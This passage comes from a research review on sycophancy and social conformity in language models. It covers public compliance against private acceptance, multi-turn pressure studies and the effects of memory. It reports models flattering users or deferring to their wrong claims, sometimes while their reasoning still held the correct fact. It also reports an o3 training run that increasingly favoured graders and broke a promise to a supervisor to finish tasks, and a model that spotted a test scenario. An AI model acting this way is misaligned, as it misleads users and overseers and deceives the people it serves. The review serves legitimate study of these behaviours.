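| Aloud, face to face | 7.1 |
| Anonymous | 5.9 |
| Anonymous, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.5 |
| Anonymous, after writing their own judgment on a pad they then wiped | 3.9 |

The difference of 1.2 errors between the first two rows is an estimate of public compliance. People who judge alone hardly ever make a mistake, so most of the remaining 5.9 errors seem to reflect private acceptance.

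That estimate has two weaknesses that also appear in the experiments on language models. First, many students didn't realise that their answers were anonymous, so the private condition was not fully private. Second, the prize more than doubled the errors even though nobody could tell who had made them, and seven of the fifteen students competing for it mentioned an obligation to their group. People can feel bound by others' expectations even when no one is watching, so private answers can still have social motives.

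Kelman's *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958) distinguished three processes where Deutsch and Gerard had two. Compliance means going along to get a good reaction, and it should last only while someone is watching. Identification means adopting a view because of a relationship with someone who holds it, and keeping it while that relationship matters. Internalization means adopting a view because it fits one's own beliefs and values, so it doesn't depend on an audience or a relationship.

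A long collaboration might produce something like identification in an assistant. The assistant would agree with the analyst as long as the text it reads presents it as her colleague, even if she won't see the answer, and it would stop agreeing in a chat without that history. Comparing public with private answers would not reveal this, because the assistant reads the same history before giving both.

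### The same wrong answer from different sources

In October 2026, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* adapted these ideas to four models, two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna). The researchers took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added one sentence supporting the wrong option that another model had picked as most plausible. They then varied the source of the claim: the user ("I believe the answer is ..."), a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources, or a lookup tool that the model itself had called.

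All of these sources changed some answers. The user's bare opinion changed more than a friend's did, but far fewer than the opinion of an apparently credible source. Models also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. In another test, the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers in the same prompt. When a model abandoned its own answer, it usually sided with whichever seemed more trustworthy, which was rarely the user.

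A model that put pleasing its user first would have done the opposite. These models seem to weigh a claim by how well supported it looks, and following a textbook to a wrong answer can even be reasonable, since textbooks are usually right. The user's greater influence compared with the friend is harder to justify, because nothing in the prompt suggests that the user knows more. Atwell and colleagues had found a similar pattern in GPT-4o mini.

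A user's opinion can also influence a model when the user attributes it to a source the model trusts. The lookup tool was among the strongest influences, but a user's report that a tool had returned the answer swayed most of the models nearly as much. If the analyst writes that the campaign's database shows no job losses, her assistant may give her statement almost as much weight as the database's own output, even though she could have misread the data.

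Even an empty reason can make a model more likely to give up a correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, did so 38% of the time when the user simply pushed back and 72% of the time when the user added a stock reason, such as a claim that the wording ruled out the other choices. It is therefore hard to change the opinion while holding "evidence and arguments" fixed, because a model may treat something as an argument when it only has the form of one.

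### When only a grader will see the answer

A language model can learn that its answer is private only from the text it reads, so an experimenter has to state this in the prompt. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told the models in one condition that the user would see the answer and might respond. In the other, they told the models that only an independent grader would see it and that the user could never retrieve it. They told the models in both conditions that the score depended only on factual correctness.

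If the models had ignored these instructions, finding no difference would mean little. Deutsch and Gerard had roughly this problem with students who didn't realise they were anonymous. The researchers therefore asked the models who would receive the response and what would determine the score. They also added a small game to the same prompt. Choosing "relay" earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while "safe" always earned 0.4. A model that correctly identified its audience and used that information would choose "relay" in the visible condition and "safe" in the private one. In other rounds, "safe" earned more in both conditions, so the researchers could detect any model that chose "relay" whenever the user would see the response.

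The user's wrong claim shifted the factual answers by a similar amount whether the user or only the grader would see them.

This weakens the idea that a model knows the right answer and hides it to please someone. Such a model should have given the grader the right answer, since it couldn't please the user there and only accuracy counted. The wrong answers look more like the models' best guesses after reading the claim, which in a person would be private acceptance.

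But even when the user could see the answer, the experiment ruled out any reward for approval, so the comparison can't show what a model does when approval matters. Approval could also be the source of the habit. If training rewarded agreement with users, a model may have learned to give their claims too much weight everywhere, including when a grader sees the answer. The models also could answer only with a letter, so they couldn't soften criticism or offer praise.

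The result also doesn't mean that the models' agreement is real. Suppose that, because the analyst said jobs are safe, her assistant says so too, and would tell the council member the same thing in private. If it had worked with someone who expected job losses, it would have told him the opposite, just as sincerely. This is deference unless the analyst's opinion is strong enough evidence to justify that difference, because the definition doesn't mention motives. Sincere deference is harder for the council member to deal with than flattery. If the assistant were flattering the analyst, he could get a second opinion by asking it when she wasn't there, but an assistant that has adopted her view would give him the same answer.

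### The cost of resisting users

A model can avoid deferring to its user by never changing its answers for anyone. To check for this, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad made half of their questions ones that the model had got wrong, and had either the user or a reliable source suggest the correct answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the correct answer in 21% of cases when the user suggested it and 27% when the reliable source did. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 78% and 98% of cases, respectively.

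A good colleague would seldom give way to a stranger's unsupported opinion but often to a reliable source. Opus 5 seldom gave way to either, and Sonnet 5 often gave way to both. Opus 5 would look much better on a sycophancy test alone, but it gave way to a textbook hardly more often than to a hunch. An analyst who brought it payroll records might find it stubborn. Sonnet 5 distinguished more between reliable sources and unsupported opinions, but it still gave way to the opinions most of the time.

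One explanation is that Opus 5 was surer of its answers, which would make it harder for anyone to sway. The researchers therefore also compared each model's behavior with and without a system prompt that warned against agreeing too readily. The warnings mentioned only the user, but they also reduced the influence of reliable sources. Across the four frontier models, the reduction in the user's influence and the reduction in reliable sources' influence had a correlation of 0.87.

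The warnings could also make a model worse at other tasks. One warning reduced how often Llama-3.1-8B, another small model from 2024, gave in to users, from 57% to 22%. But the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, also fell, from 57% to 36%.

The researchers then looked for the weights responsible. Working with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they collected 512 examples per model in which it gave in to a user. For each weight $w$, they estimated how much less likely those answers would become if they set that weight to zero:

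$$S(w) = -\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's loss on the answer it gave, which is higher when the answer is less likely, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the examples. They left unchanged the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions. They then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, about one weight in ten million.

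On new questions, Llama gave in to the user in 38% of cases, down from 57%, and Qwen in 29%, down from 51%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size changed almost nothing. Both models still scored close to their original results on standard tests, so the pruning had not simply broken them.

Pruning made the models less responsive to professors and textbooks, even when the source was correcting a mistake. None of the examples used to choose the weights contained a professor or textbook. The table gives the average movement towards a claim, in log-odds, before and after pruning.

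| Claim | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer from the user | 5.6 → 3.6 | 16.4 → 9.4 |
| Correct answer from a reliable source | 6.1 → 2.9 | 24.9 → 18.7 |

Llama lost a larger share of its useful updating than of its deference, and Qwen lost a smaller share. Both models lost some of each, but in different proportions, which leaves some hope for a method that removes more of the deference than of the useful updating.

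The researchers also chose a new set of weights using only claims from reliable sources. About 39% of the new set for Llama and 30% for Qwen had also been in the original set. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples of deference gave overlaps of 85% and 70%, while a selection based on recalling facts gave about 1%. Deference to users and learning from sources therefore share some machinery in these two models, but a good deal of each may be separate. (Other work on the inside of models approaches the question through their internal representations.)

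Pruning did not consistently reduce overly positive feedback or validation of users' personal views. An assistant might therefore stop adopting the analyst's factual claims but still overpraise her drafts, and the reverse seems equally possible.

### Models that do conform in front of others

Six months earlier, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues had found in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) that an audience can affect a model's choice. In their scenario, 20 people at a meeting voted on whether to display a banana or an apple. The prompt told the model that it privately preferred one fruit and that the colleagues it had asked all preferred the other. In one version the ballot was secret, and in the other everyone would see each person's vote.

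With four colleagues against them, four of the six models switched more often when the vote was public. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to publicity alone, but it switched much more often when it was also told that the vote would count in its performance review. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad had ruled out this kind of consequence in both of their conditions, so a model that showed no audience effect in their test could still show a large one in this test.

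Another variation, closer to a long collaboration, described the colleagues either as strangers the model would never work with again or as regular teammates it would keep working with. Four of the six models conformed more with the teammates. Llama-3.1-70B could not conform more because it already conformed every time in a public vote, and Llama-3.1-8B conformed about as often regardless of the teammates, the public ballot or the performance review. The relationship was only two sentences in a prompt, so a model with six months of real exchanges might behave differently.

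*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) reports much larger gaps between private and public statements. In August 2026, YS placed 20 agents at a time in group discussions of a policy, such as a return to the office, and gave 16 of them a private belief that the policy was a bad idea. He told them to be completely honest when he asked them in private. In the discussion, between 64% and 94% of the agents given this belief did not oppose the policy, depending on which of eight models played them.

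The original instructions told these agents to fit in and described the policy as popular. YS removed both parts, and conformity rates still ranged from 52% to 92%. He concludes that the conformity comes from the interaction rather than the instructions. That conclusion seems too strong, because the prompt still labelled the agent's opinion "your private belief", which a model could reasonably take as a hint not to share it. He also scored statements by keywords and counted neutral ones as conforming, so an agent that only asked a question could count as suppressing its view. However, when human readers checked 100 scenarios, they found more conformity than the keyword scoring did.

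A more fundamental difference between these studies and the audience test is the source of the model's own view. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad used answers that the models had reached from their own knowledge. Bito's group and YS wrote the private view into the prompt, so their models were playing characters who believe one thing and face pressure to say another. The results show that models can produce a gap between private and stated views when given such a role, but not that an assistant is hiding an opinion about the minimum wage from the analyst.

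The kind of question also matters. Which fruit looks better in a room is a matter of taste, so voting with one's colleagues does no harm and may be good manners. On a factual question, going along means giving a worse answer. The analyst's forecast falls between the two, because it will turn out true or false but nobody can check it yet.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, measured how much a model's conformity depends on its own uncertainty. In October 2026 they had six newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, each fill the blank in a sentence 100 times to find the spread of that model's answers. Each model then chose between pairs of words, first alone and then after reading that other participants had all chosen the word it favoured less.

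With ten other participants, the models moved 49 percentage points towards a word they had sometimes written. They moved 30 points towards a word of similar meaning that they had never written, and didn't move at all towards a word with a very different meaning. A single participant moved them 22 points towards a word they had sometimes written. One person had much less effect on Asch's students, who made errors in only 3.6% of cases against a single opponent, but the lines they were matching had one obviously correct answer.

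These shifts aren't failures in themselves, since choosing another suitable word isn't a mistake, but they do suggest where to expect deference. An assistant that already finds both forecasts plausible may adopt the analyst's just because she asserts it, yet it would resist her on a claim it finds absurd. Testing it on obvious falsehoods would then give a reassuring result but little evidence of how it responds to her on the minimum wage.

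### Whose wishes a model follows

These experiments described each audience in the prompt, and a capable model may recognise such a description as a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.5 read that a grader and the users wanted different styles of code, took the contrast for a test, and wrote what the users wanted. In July 2026 this team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, published a method that avoids the problem by teaching the model what each audience wants before the test begins.

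They take two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learns that the automated grader that scores its work prefers, say, double quotation marks in code, and that the company's leadership prefers single ones. The other learns the reverse. Both copies then receive ordinary coding tasks that don't mention anyone's preference. If $R$ is the share of programs with double quotation marks, the measure is

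$$\Delta = \text{logit}\,R(\text{grader wants double}) - \text{logit}\,R(\text{grader wants single}),$$

where the leadership always wants the opposite of the grader. A positive value means that the model follows the grader, and a negative one means that it follows the leadership.

The two parties must want opposite things. In early trials the team taught models the preference of only one party, and the models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. For example, a model trained to please the company's leadership learned that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, if the analyst's assistant learns only that she thinks jobs are safe, it may infer that her employer and any future grader agree and that the evidence supports her.

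To validate the method, the team trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership, and checked whether the method could distinguish them. It mostly could, but the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model rather than to the method. It is still a concern for anyone who wants to measure deference to users.

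They then applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Over the run, the model sided more and more with the grader against users and leadership, while its choices between users and leadership changed little. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but finishing the job meant breaking that promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when it had learned the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

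These versions of o3 are not the model that the public used, and the experiments concerned code and promises rather than opinions. But they raise the possibility that an assistant may agree with the analyst because it has learned to expect graders to reward agreement. Hiding the answer from her can't test this, because the assistant would still be trying to satisfy a grader and its answer wouldn't change. A sentence in the prompt stating that only facts count might not override that training.

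Training two copies of the assistant to hold contrastive beliefs could test this directly. One copy would learn that graders reward agreement while users want independent advice, and the other would learn the reverse. If the first copy agreed with the analyst more often, its agreement would depend on the expected reward rather than on what she wanted. She couldn't run this test herself, because it requires retraining the model.

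## Opinion-shift experiments over many turns

Most of the tests so far gave a model a single message. To study a long exchange, researchers usually ask the model for its view, let it talk or work for a while, and then ask the same question again. The analyst could do this by asking in January and again in June whether the wage rise will cause job losses, and she wouldn't need to invent a user with the opposite opinion. But she would be comparing the assistant's answer with its own earlier answer instead of with what it would have told someone else, so a changed answer could come from either learning or deference.

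Between 2023 and 2025, the common opinion-shift experiment was a rebuttal test, in which a user disputes a model's correct answer and researchers count how often the model abandons it. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traces these tests from FlipFlop, which has a single challenge, to SYCON-Bench, which has five turns. Rebuttal tests are now mainly of historical interest.

### Six models from 2025, asked twice

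Geng, Chen and colleagues ran the before-and-after design on six models in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025). They used "belief" for two things an outsider can observe, stated beliefs and behavior. A stated belief is the model's choice between a supporting and an opposing statement. Behavior is what the model does in a task where each option implies a stance, such as approving or denying an application. GPT-5-mini judged which stance each action reflected. A shift means that the model's choice or action changed after the exchange.

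In half of the study, one model tried to change another's mind. The topics were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model would accept and another would refuse on safety grounds. In the debate version, two models that started on opposite sides argued with each other. In the persuasion version, one model had ten rounds to win the other over using a single technique: facts, values, social norms, empathy, or endorsements from respected people.

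In the other half, which involved no arguing, the models read up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive writing or researched such works on the web. They answered 51 political questions before and after. The table gives the percentages of stated beliefs and of behaviors that changed, in that order.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
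| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

These are all 2025 models, and their developers have since released newer ones.

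The persuasion column matches the results for arguments from facts, which changed more of GPT-5's answers than any other technique. The other four techniques each changed between 61% and 66% of its answers, so the kind of argument made little difference. It mattered more for Claude Sonnet 4, where facts changed 27% of answers and endorsements only 15%.

The team also varied the number of rounds from two to ten for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Stated views changed early and then levelled off, while behavior kept changing as the conversation got longer. If the analyst's assistant worked the same way, it might say after one morning that it agreed with her, and only later start choosing different studies for the memo. She would miss the later change if she only asked for its opinion every week.

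On ten political questions, three conservative texts changed Grok 4's answer 90% of the time, and the rate was the same after the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences most relevant to each question. They conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than its content on the topic. But the ten most relevant sentences alone changed 77% of the answers, so either framing or relevant content seems to have been enough for this model. The instructions may also have contributed. The model had to summarise the parts that "fully capture the spirit of the document", so it had just written a faithful conservative summary when it was asked the question again. Part of the shift could be the model staying consistent with that summary.

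### What the difference can contain

Some of the movement behind GPT-5's 54.7% may have been justified rather than a sign of weakness. The two models in a debate started on opposite sides of every question, so if one had the better case, the other should have moved. Geng and colleagues did not grade the arguments, so the figure does not separate justified movement from weakness.

The result also depends on the model's partner. GPT-5 apparently faced Claude Sonnet 4, which often refused the disputed requests. The researchers suggest that Claude persuaded its partner that these requests could be harmful. GPT-5's larger shift could therefore mean that it was easier to persuade or that its partner was more persuasive.

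Some answers would have changed without persuasion or social pressure. A model that favors two answers about equally may give a different one when asked again immediately, and a long conversation about an unrelated topic, such as gardening, might also change its answers. A neutral conversation of the same length would control for both effects, but Geng and colleagues do not report one. Their percentages therefore combine persuasion, social pressure, length and chance in unknown proportions.

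Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, came closer to such a control. They had Claude Opus 4.6 play three users, one who believed a claim, one who rejected it and one who was undecided. Each user had five-turn conversations in Brazilian Portuguese with 13 models about 38 topics, from the death penalty to pension reform. In one version the user kept asking for the model's opinion, while in the other the user argued a side without asking for it.

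Many models at first declined to give the undecided user an opinion, but when this user kept asking, they took a side in 96% of conversations by the fourth turn. Comparing only the first and last answers would have shown a large shift, although the user had never favoured a side. The final verdicts also varied by chance, agreeing only 79% of the time when the team ran 148 conversations twice with identical settings.

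Comparing responses to the two opinionated users gave a fairer test, since a model that sides with both is following the user. The median model sided with both on 50% of topics when the users asked for its opinion and on 79% when they argued. When the users argued, GPT-5.4 sided with both on 76% of topics, Claude Opus 4.6 on 37%, Kimi K2 on 24% and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 8%.

Could these models simply have learned from good arguments on both sides? Probably not, because of a property of Bayes' rule. Let $H$ be the claim and $e$ the arguments that a supporter might bring. Before the conversation, a consistent reasoner's probabilities satisfy

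$$P(H \mid \text{supporter}) = \sum_e P(e \mid \text{supporter})\,P(H \mid e, \text{supporter}).$$

Once a model knows it is talking to a supporter of the death penalty, the conversation should not, on average, change the probability it assigns to the death penalty being justified. Supporters will argue for it whether or not it is justified. A surprisingly strong argument should move the model towards their view, and a surprisingly weak one should move it away. A model that regularly ends up agreeing with whoever is talking has failed to allow for people picking arguments for their own side. The analyst's assistant faces the same problem over six months, because she will naturally bring it more material that supports her forecast.

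Nogueira and colleagues also tested how much the quality of the arguments mattered. They took 200 cases in which a model had favoured one side with the undecided user, and had a new user argue the opposite. When Claude Opus 4.6 played the new user, the model reversed its position in 71% of these cases. With either of two weaker models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sabiazinho-4, in that role, it did so in 59%. Better arguing may have added about 12 points, but most of the reversals didn't require a strong arguer. When the model had started out neutral, the gap was smaller, with 84% for the strongest arguer and 77% for the weakest.

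### Twenty-five turns with a user who is wrong

Tang and colleagues ran longer conversations with newer models in September 2026. They started from 100 questions that each contained a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who never doubted the assumption, adapted to each reply, and had to give a new argument every turn. It also judged the replies, including its own when it was the model under test. A model "collapsed" when it asserted the false claim in its own voice, without conditions.

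| Model | Collapsed within 5 turns | Within 10 | Within 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |

The figures include the 2% to 8% of questions that the model never answered correctly in the first place. The same models resisted better when the user pushed a stereotype about a group of people. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 gave in within 25 turns in about a fifth of those conversations.

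The user was always wrong in these conversations, so good arguments can't excuse the results, though they might excuse GPT-5's. Each conversation ended at the first collapse, so the running percentage could never fall, whether or not pressure built up. A better measure is the share of surviving conversations that collapsed in each block of five turns. For GPT-5.6 Terra this was 27% in turns 6 to 10 and between 11% and 17% in each later block. For Claude Sonnet 5 it fell from 34% to 7%. The least stable answers probably collapsed first, and many of the rest held. Pressure could still have accumulated on individual questions, but these totals are not evidence that a model becomes easier to sway the longer its user insists.

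The model's position weakened on 44% of turns when the simulated user appealed to emotion, compared with 22% when it simply disagreed and 20% when it used faulty logic. The simulated user chose its tactics as it went along, so it may have appealed to emotion when the model's position was already weakening.

In models that write out their reasoning before answering, the correct fact was often still present in the reasoning at the moment of collapse. For the false assumptions, this was true of 50% of the collapses the team could examine for Claude Sonnet 5 and 83% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In one case, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and planned a correction, but left the correction out of its reply. That looks like public compliance, whereas the hidden-answer test in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* pointed towards private acceptance. The conditions differed,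 though. In the hidden-answer test, the models were told that only factual correctness counted, while here they faced a user who kept pressing the point.

Developers also simulate long interactions before a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes about 3,200 sessions in which one model probed another's behavior and a third scored it. The company found less drift in the model's character over long interactions. When a user pushes Opus 5 on something it knows is incorrect, the company found, it agrees more often than Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Mythos Preview but less often than Anthropic's other recent models.

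This is surprising because Opus 5 was the harder of the two to move when a user offered a single unsupported suggestion. Resisting one suggestion and resisting repeated pushing may be different abilities. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 and gave slightly more discouraging or moralising replies. None of these findings comes from comparing a model's opinion before and after a conversation, and an assistant that keeps its character for six months could still adopt the analyst's forecast.

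### Separating pressure from reasons

*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) argues that a test that records only whether a model yields cannot show why. An experiment can show more if it separately varies the reasons given to the model and how strongly the user insists.

*BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) did this with 36 scenarios from fields such as healthcare, finance and public policy. For example, if the claim is that a patient should receive antibiotics, the evidence is a relevant medical fact, and the pressure comes from someone with a stake in the decision who wants antibiotics but adds no fact. To keep the prompts similar, versions without the evidence replace it with a cue that points the same way but tells the model nothing relevant, and versions without the pressure replace that person with someone who has no preferred answer. This gives four versions of each scenario.

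Let $Y_{ep}$ be the model's average probability for the claim, where $e$ and $p$ are 1 if the prompt contains real evidence or real pressure and 0 if it contains the stand-in. When both favour the claim, their effects are

$$E = \tfrac12\big[(Y_{10}-Y_{00}) + (Y_{11}-Y_{01})\big], \qquad P = \tfrac12\big[(Y_{01}-Y_{00}) + (Y_{11}-Y_{10})\big].$$

A good colleague would have a large $E$ and a $P$ near zero. Guo and Cui also asked for a verdict (support, oppose or uncertain) and a recommended action. For these, a score of 1 means the model always moved in the direction the evidence or pressure favoured, and −1 means it always moved the other way. Qwen3-8B's verdicts followed evidence (0.35) more than pressure (0.12). Its recommended actions barely responded to evidence (−0.04) and moved somewhat with pressure (0.18). A model like this could assess the payroll records correctly and still recommend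 what the analyst wanted.

That contrast did not hold in another analysis of the same model, apparently with different sampling settings, where evidence had a larger effect than pressure on actions too (about 0.56 against 0.26). The measured effect of pressure on actions also dropped from 0.26 to −0.04 when Guo and Cui replaced the person without a preference with one who encouraged the model to follow the evidence. Their models were small and each scenario was short, so the design is more useful to the analyst than the numbers.

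Guo and Cui also tested the design on simulated data. Under pressure, one simulated responder changed its judgment by 0.8 and its wording by another 0.1, while a second changed its judgment by 0.1 and its wording by another 0.8. Both final answers moved by 0.9, so Guo and Cui could not tell the two responders apart without measuring judgment separately. A longer conversation wouldn't solve this if the researcher still saw only the answers.

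*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), which also tests small open models, compares two prompts that contain the same evidence. One presents it as a reference note and the other puts it after the words "I think", so any difference in the models' responses comes from who seems to be supplying the evidence. However, the prompts that apply pressure without evidence always push a wrong answer, while the evidence always supports the right one. Directly comparing how often models change their answers under pressure and in response to evidence would therefore confuse the effect of having reasons with the effect of being right.

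*BeliefShift* resembles a longer version of these experiments, following 2,400 simulated users over 10 to 50 sessions each. In some sessions the user meets new evidence, and in others the conversation could nudge them without any. Its Evidence Sensitivity Index is the share of evidence sessions in which the model's recorded belief changed noticeably, minus the same share for sessions without evidence. With access to earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63 and GPT-4o 0.42.

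But the index measures how well a model tracks the user's beliefs. After each session, the model estimates what the user now thinks, and the researchers compare its estimate with human labels. An assistant that noticed every change in the analyst's opinion and agreed with her each time could get a perfect score. The index is useful for assessing memory, but it provides little evidence of how independent the model's own opinions are.

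The benchmark's separate measure of drift has a more basic problem. For sessions without evidence, it multiplies the change in the model's estimate by the change in the user's actual belief. If the user's belief hasn't changed, the product is zero and the published formula gives any model the best possible score of 1. If the belief has changed slightly, a model that tracks it correctly scores worse. The reported scores, between 0.57 and 0.81, are therefore hard to interpret. Alternating sessions with and without evidence is still a good idea, and a researcher could reuse it by asking the assistant for its own view at the end of each session.

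### Signs of a lasting change of view

When a colleague says she has changed her mind, people expect her to act differently, revise related opinions, and still hold the new view a week later. Researchers have tested models for some of these signs much more thoroughly than for others.

Actions have had the most attention, and they often differ from stated opinions. After the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 25% of its stated beliefs but 40% of its behaviors. Some of this gap may come from the tasks. In one, the model processes an entry application at a border, and denying a traveller whose papers are missing counts as support for stricter immigration controls. An official who favours open borders might make the same decision because the rules require it. In another, allowing a street performance under a long list of conditions counts as supporting it. Actions are therefore not necessarily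 a more accurate measure of what a model thinks. The analyst would learn more from a task that leaves the model a real choice, such as which five of twenty studies to include in the memo.

Researchers have done less to test whether a change of opinion carries over to related questions. An assistant that has really concluded that jobs are safe should also expect fewer closures and give a lower probability to the statement that jobs are at risk. Guo and Cui tested the latter, the simplest kind of consistency, in 12 scenarios by asking three small models about a claim and its exact opposite. Llama3.1-8B had the largest errors and gave the same verdict three times in a row in only 49% of cases, compared with 98% or more for the other two. It is doubtful whether a model this unstable had a view that an argument could change. In the reading experiments, one book shifted answers on many political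 questions. This looser spread could come from a general change of tone, without the model having worked out what follows from any particular conclusion.

Unlike a person, a model without memory starts each new chat from its original view, however convincing the earlier conversation was, so a shift can last only as long as the model can read something that preserves it. Geng and colleagues asked their second question immediately and left how long the shifts last to later research. Nogueira's group stopped after five turns, and Tang's group stopped each conversation at the first collapse, so neither could see whether a model would later return to its old answer.

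If a fresh instance reaches the analyst's forecast after reading only the payroll records and the arguments, that material was enough to produce the new view. If it does so only when a stored note mentions that she expects no job losses, her opinion is still influencing the forecast.

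## Experiments with real conversation histories and stored memories

By month six, the analyst may ask for a forecast without saying what she expects. The assistant can still get this information from her old conversations or a profile that summarises them. Researchers can measure how much this stored material affects a model's answers by asking the same question with and without it. Most studies have used invented users, which lets the researchers decide what each user believes, but Jain and colleagues used the histories of real people.

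### Two weeks of everyday questions

The 38 participants, all students at American colleges, sent their everyday questions to a website that ran GPT-4.1 Mini. Each student had one continuous conversation of 14 to 277 queries, on subjects such as budgeting, food, coursework and statistics code.

The team then gave these histories to five models and asked for advice on ten everyday conflicts. In one, a flight is cancelled and the user goes to a hotel for the night, leaving behind a friend who has no visa and can't leave the airport. Most descriptions ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong, so a reply that didn't even hint that the user was at fault counted as sycophantic. GPT-4o scored the replies, and its scores matched the majority of three human raters on 81.5% of a sample.

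Each model answered under four conditions: no context, unrelated text as long as the student's history, the real history, and a memory profile of up to 20 sentences drawn from that history. The table gives the share of sycophantic replies with no context and, for the other conditions, the change from that share in percentage points. Changes marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

| Model | No context | Unrelated text | Real history | Memory profile |
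|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −1 (n.s.) | +2 (n.s.) | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | −9 | +5 (n.s.) | +3 (n.s.) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | −6 (n.s.) |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |

Strictly speaking, the last two columns describe only the regression's reference group, students who were neither men nor liberals, but the other groups did not differ significantly.

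The unrelated text came from conversations that ChatGPT had generated about facts and writing tasks. It contains nothing about the student, so any change it causes comes from having a long context, not from knowing the person. The before-and-after experiments of Geng and colleagues lacked this control. For Gemini, unrelated text produced 9 of the 12 points that the real history produced, and for GPT-4.1 Mini it produced the whole effect. For Llama, real histories seem to add about ten points beyond the effect of unrelated text. However, Llama answered in gibberish after many of the long texts, and once the team had excluded those, only 17 unrelated texts and 23 histories remained.

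GPT-5.1's apparent immunity in the table depends on the baseline. Unrelated text made the model stricter, so its replies were about 14 points more lenient with a real history than with unrelated text of the same length. In a regression that pooled all the conditions, the memory profile also had a small but statistically significant effect on GPT-5.1, of about 6 points.

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues added another control, a conversation with a different user. They gave 14 models questions in which invented users made a claim. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 points. A personal conversation also raised it, even when it came from a different user, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. Because the claim was in the question itself, the context only changed how readily the models agreed with it.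 Some of the assistant's agreeableness in June might therefore have appeared even if its six months of chats had been another person's.

The large effect of memory profiles is harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed when it read a student's whole history, but became 33 points more lenient when it read 20 sentences drawn from that history. The history contained everything in the profile, so missing information can't explain the difference. But the prompt with the profile also included an instruction to base the response on the user's personality, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction had more effect than the profile's content. Giving a model the profile without the instruction would test that.

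### Political views that a model can infer

The experiment had no version in which the user thought they were wrong, so a lenient answer to "Was I wrong?" isn't quite deference to an opinion. Another part of the study comes closer to testing that. The team asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to explain one policy that the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes. The students then compared two explanations, one written by a model with the student's history and one without it, and rated from 1 to 4 how closely each reflected their own politics.

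On average, the history made no significant difference. But the students had also rated how well each model could describe their politics from their conversations. Where students rated the description very accurate, the history raised the similarity rating by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.25 for GPT-4.1 Mini, compared with cases where the model declined to guess.

The likely reason is that a model can't lean towards views it can't infer. Somebody who asks about recipes and regression models reveals little about their views on immigration policy. Claude described the politics of 45% of the students at least somewhat accurately, and GPT-4.1 Mini did so for 71%, so the average includes many students whose views the model couldn't mirror. After six months of work on the minimum wage, any model could guess the analyst's opinion and so could mirror it.

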